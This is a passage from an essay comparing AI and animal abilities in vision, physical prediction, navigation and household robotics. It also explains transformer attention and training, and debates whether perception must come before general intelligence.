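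More encouragingly, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for its better models on a test of predicting how objects move when something acts on them. However, a model passed if its predicted picture was closer to the correct outcome than to the starting picture, which is a fairly low standard.

### Rooms, routes and unfamiliar homes

An animal also has to know where it is. In 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues showed AI systems videos of someone walking through a building and asked about sizes, distances and routes. People averaged 79%, about 33 points more than the best system. A year later an overlapping group reported 67.5% for a model it had trained on a large collection of spatial questions, though the model did poorly when it had to remember or count things over hours of video. A Stanford group measured a related weakness with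 a test called QuantiPhy. In Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy*, Ehsan Adeli, who led the work, explains that models seem to rely on memorised facts when they estimate quantities such as speed. A model might guess a car's speed from general facts about cars, without measuring how far this one has moved.

Robots face a harder version of the problem because their mistakes change what they see next. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence put a wheeled robot with two arms into unfamiliar homes and asked it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The company had trained it on about 400 hours of similar work in around 100 other homes, plus much more data from other robots and the web. The robot could often put dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket, but it also made mistakes no person would. Later that year the company reported that a new version had folded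 laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption.

Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge was a harder test in 2025, with 50 long household chores in a simulated home. The winning team scored 26%, even with partial credit. Robots are improving quickly, so this figure may already understate what they can do.

### What a mouse or a cat could pass

Comparing these scores with human scores tells us little about mammals in general. Mice can't name dog breeds, and their eyesight is very blurred by human standards. The BabyVision puzzles are mostly diagrams that no one could explain to a cat. A machine may fail them and still see better than a mouse in some respects, or pass them and still be unable to do things a mouse does routinely.

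| Task | Machines | People | Mouse or cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 96.4% in 2015 | 94.9% (one person) | Can learn to tell a few objects apart |
| BabyVision puzzles | 49.7% in January 2026, up to 85.6% in August | 94.1% | Mostly no way to ask |
| Spotting impossible events (IntPhys 2) | Mostly near chance, higher with some probes | Nearly perfect | Probably some of them |
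| Distances and routes from video | 67.5% in 2025 | 79% | Good at routes, though not from video |
| Chores in a simulated home | 26% in 2025 | No comparable score | Can't do the chores, but can move around a new home |

In 2009 Davide Zoccolan and colleagues showed that rats can recognise an object when its size and viewing angle change, so rodents have a modest version of the ability that ImageNet tests. Cats will look for an object behind the screen where they saw it disappear. They usually fail to find it if someone puts it in a container, moves the container behind a screen and secretly empties it there, so a cat would probably fail some tests of physical prediction.

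Animals are much further ahead of machines when they have to act in a new place. In 2021 Matthew Rosenberg, Markus Meister and colleagues put mice in a dark maze with 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. After about ten rewards, the mice were making long, direct runs to the water. They also seemed to find their way back to the entrance after going deep into the maze only once. Evolution had prepared them for life in tunnels, but no one had trained them on other mazes. They navigated without sight, so even perfect vision would be only part of what Zador wants from an artificial mouse.

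Machines passed mammal-level vision about a decade ago on the argument's easier reading, but by late 2026 they had not clearly reached it on the stricter reading, which includes predicting events and navigating.

### One training method for many kinds of data

If premise 2 is true, a method good enough for vision will also work for other things. The networks that reason best today are mostly transformers, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 for translating text. These networks didn't descend directly from the vision networks of 2012.

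A transformer receives a sequence of items and represents each one as a list of numbers. The main operation, called attention, lets an item collect information from the others. An item sends out a query q, every item i offers a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and all of these are lists of numbers calculated by trained connections. The network then works out

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

aᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

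Here q·kᵢ is large when the query matches the key, and d is the length of the two lists. The weights aᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the network is processing "it" in "The cat ignored the mouse because it was full", and the scores are 2 for "cat", 0 for "mouse" and far below 0 for everything else. The weights are then 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for "mouse", so "it" takes most of its information from "cat".

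The transformer's equations are not specific to words. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut photographs into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The transformer can then combine information from a square that shows an ear with information from one that shows a tail. With enough training pictures, the transformer worked as well as the best convolutional networks, though it has much less built-in knowledge about images.

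Engineers have since turned many other kinds of data into sequences of this kind. For sound, they measure the strength of each frequency every hundredth of a second. For a robot's arm, they can divide each direction of movement into 256 steps, so a movement becomes a short string of numbers. In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a real arm.

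The training procedure is nearly the same in every case. Engineers define a cost L, use backpropagation to find out how it would change with each connection w, and adjust the connection by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Most of what differs is in the data, the input coding, the cost and whatever training comes later:

| Data | Input coding | Typical cost in the first stage | Typical later training |
|---|---|---|---|
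| Text | Fragments of words | Error in predicting the next fragment | Examples of good answers, then rewards |
| Images and video | Square patches | Error in predicting captions or hidden parts | Questions about pictures |
| Speech | Strength of each frequency over time | Error in predicting the transcript | Examples from a particular language or job |
| Robot movement | Camera images, instructions and joint positions | Difference from what a human operator did | Practice with corrections and rewards |

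For text, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the fragment that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. In later training with rewards, a model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times and get it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25.

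The network learns in all three of the ways that Doya assigned to the cortex, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia. It finds structure in unlabelled data, copies correct examples and learns from reward, and backpropagation adjusts the network in each case. This looks a lot like what Marblestone and colleagues proposed, with one way of training and many cost functions.

Today one network often handles several of these jobs. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes a single model for reasoning, coding, working as an agent and understanding images. The later model that did well on BabyVision is a language model with an added image encoder. A quarter of its 64 main layers use ordinary attention, and the rest use an operation that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of what came before. If engineers can replace most of the attention in a transformer without losing its abilities, then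 the general training method is probably more important than this design.

Transfer of skills from one kind of data to another is harder to show. In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues took a transformer trained on text, froze nearly all of its connections and trained the rest to classify small photographs. It did about as well as a transformer trained entirely on the photographs. This resembles the ferret experiments, with text in place of sound. But Danielle Rothermel and colleagues found that the comparison had used badly chosen learning rates. With better ones, the text-trained network had an advantage only if they retrained all of its connections. Training on text had helped, but it had not produced a ready-made module for seeing.

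### What general learners imply about the brain

Transformers strengthen Zhu's case that powerful general learners exist, but this evidence can raise the probability that the cortex contains one only up to a limit. Suppose that someone in 2010 had given a 50% chance that a powerful general learner was possible, and a 60% chance that one would have evolved in the cortex if it was. Their probability for a general learner in the cortex would have been 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Learning that general learners are possible would raise this to 60%, and they would need evidence about brains to go higher.

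Transformers also learn under conditions that no animal experiences. By the age of 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many. Because a brain learns from so much less, it might need built-in structure that a transformer doesn't. Attention also compares an item with a long list of earlier ones that a computer stores exactly, and nobody knows whether the cortex has an equivalent.

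The distance to human-level AI depends more on whether general learning methods exist than on whether the cortex uses one. Engineers already have a method that can learn both vision and mathematics, so they don't have to wait for neuroscientists to find the brain's.

### Research mathematics before household chores

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. No robot has made comparable progress towards the abilities of a cat.

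The same model also did well in unfamiliar surroundings, as long as they were abstract. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into logical rules and planned in a shorthand it invented. Brooks had rejected this kind of symbolic reasoning as a starting point for AI because the robots of his day did badly with it. But these games have no blurred images, slippery objects or time pressure, so they lack most of the difficulties a mouse faces.

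Good vision isn't closely linked to good reasoning among current systems. In Qwen's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions but only 12.6% on BabyVision, which consists of puzzles for small children. Qwen's own model scored slightly lower on the science questions, at 89.2%, but more than five times as high on BabyVision. Qwen competes with Anthropic, but Chen and colleagues had independently measured a similar BabyVision score, 14.2%, for an earlier version of Claude.

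This record supports half of Moravec's view. Perception and movement have been harder to automate than abstract thought, but abstract thought in machines has not depended on them. Developers therefore don't have to match an animal's abilities before they can match human ones. Many kinds of intellectual work need only enough vision to read a screen, and machines already have that. Qwen reports that its model completed 84.3% of the tasks in a test of ordinary computer use, and people completed about 72% on the test's original version.

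The record is less damaging to the claim that mammal-level vision would be sufficient. Suppose we take the easier reading and date the milestone to 2015. How much remained depends on what "most of the way" measures:

- In research insight, the answer might be "most". Backpropagation, large networks and graphics processors were all in use. The main additions were the transformer, training on vast amounts of unlabelled text, and later training with rewards. That is close to the one to three breakthroughs that Karnofsky allowed for in 2016, though he was describing transformative AI and it is debatable how to count them.
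- In computing power, very little of the distance was behind us. Epoch AI's estimates are about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train the 2012 ImageNet network and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which is 40 million times as many.
- In calendar time, developers have needed at least another 11 years, and human-level AI had still not clearly arrived by October 2026.

### The human text behind these systems

Supporters of an animal-first approach have a good reply to the order of events. Language models learned from text that people could write only because they already had eyes, hands and a mammal's brain. A textbook proof is the product of an intelligence that evolution built on top of perception, and a model can learn from the proof without repeating that process. On this view, language models show that a machine can skip perception only when it learns from others who have perceived the world.

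Machines are strong in mathematics and programming partly because text on those subjects is plentiful. Text is almost useless for teaching someone to catch a ball, and people rarely write down how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato because everyone already knows. A network that learned from the written part of culture gained many human abilities, which fits Cannell's claim that nearly all of an adult mind comes from culture.

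Human text can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It needed almost no perception, because it received the exact position of every stone. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate unlimited practice and check the results. Parts of mathematics are similar, since a computer can check a formal proof. Language models can also succeed on new problems and new games, which shows that they do more than repeat their training text. But they may still have learned the methods they apply from that text.

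The reply matters more for theories of the brain than for forecasts. Systems trained on human text are poor evidence about the order of steps evolution had to follow, and Zador could still be right that language was a small addition to an ape's brain. But developers can use that text whether or not it counts as cheating. A company that built a machine with a mouse's abilities could train it on the same text, so the remaining distance to human intelligence might be short. Much of that progress would come from the text, which the company could have used without first building a mouse-level machine.

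### Vision learned the human way

Supporters can also argue that the original idea hasn't been tested. Yudkowsky expected vision to generalise if engineers obtained it "the human way", and no one knows whether they have. According to Yamins's list, the networks of 2016 differed from a brain in design, goal, data and learning rule. Later networks have removed some of these differences, especially the need for labels, but they still learn by backpropagation, and many of the best have become less like the monkey's cortex.

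The nearest available test is to train a network mainly on images or video. LeCun's former group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video without any text. After further training on at most 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a real robot arm and pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. This shows that learning from watching can transfer to acting, though the tasks were simple.

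Evidence that image and video generators can reason is mixed. In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Veo 3, a video generator, could solve small mazes by producing a video of the solution. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for the previous version. But when Chen and colleagues had three image generators draw their answers to a set of visual puzzles, the best scored 18.3%, and none solved any mazes. These generators also learn from written descriptions of pictures, so their successes don't show what can be learned from vision alone.

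If supporters can dismiss every disappointing system as insufficiently brain-like, no result can count against their view. They need a standard for "the human way" that doesn't depend on how well the system generalises, such as Feather and colleagues' test, which compares a model's internal activity with an animal's. Researchers could take a network that passed this test for vision, train it on planning or language with the same learning rule and a fixed amount of data, and compare it with an ordinary network of the same size that had seen the same images. If the brain-like network learned the new task from a tenth of the examples, Yudkowsky's expectation would look right. If the two needed about the same number, a mammal's way of seeing would have no special connection with the rest of intelligence. Nobody can run this experiment yet, because no network seems to have met that standard for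 a whole visual system.
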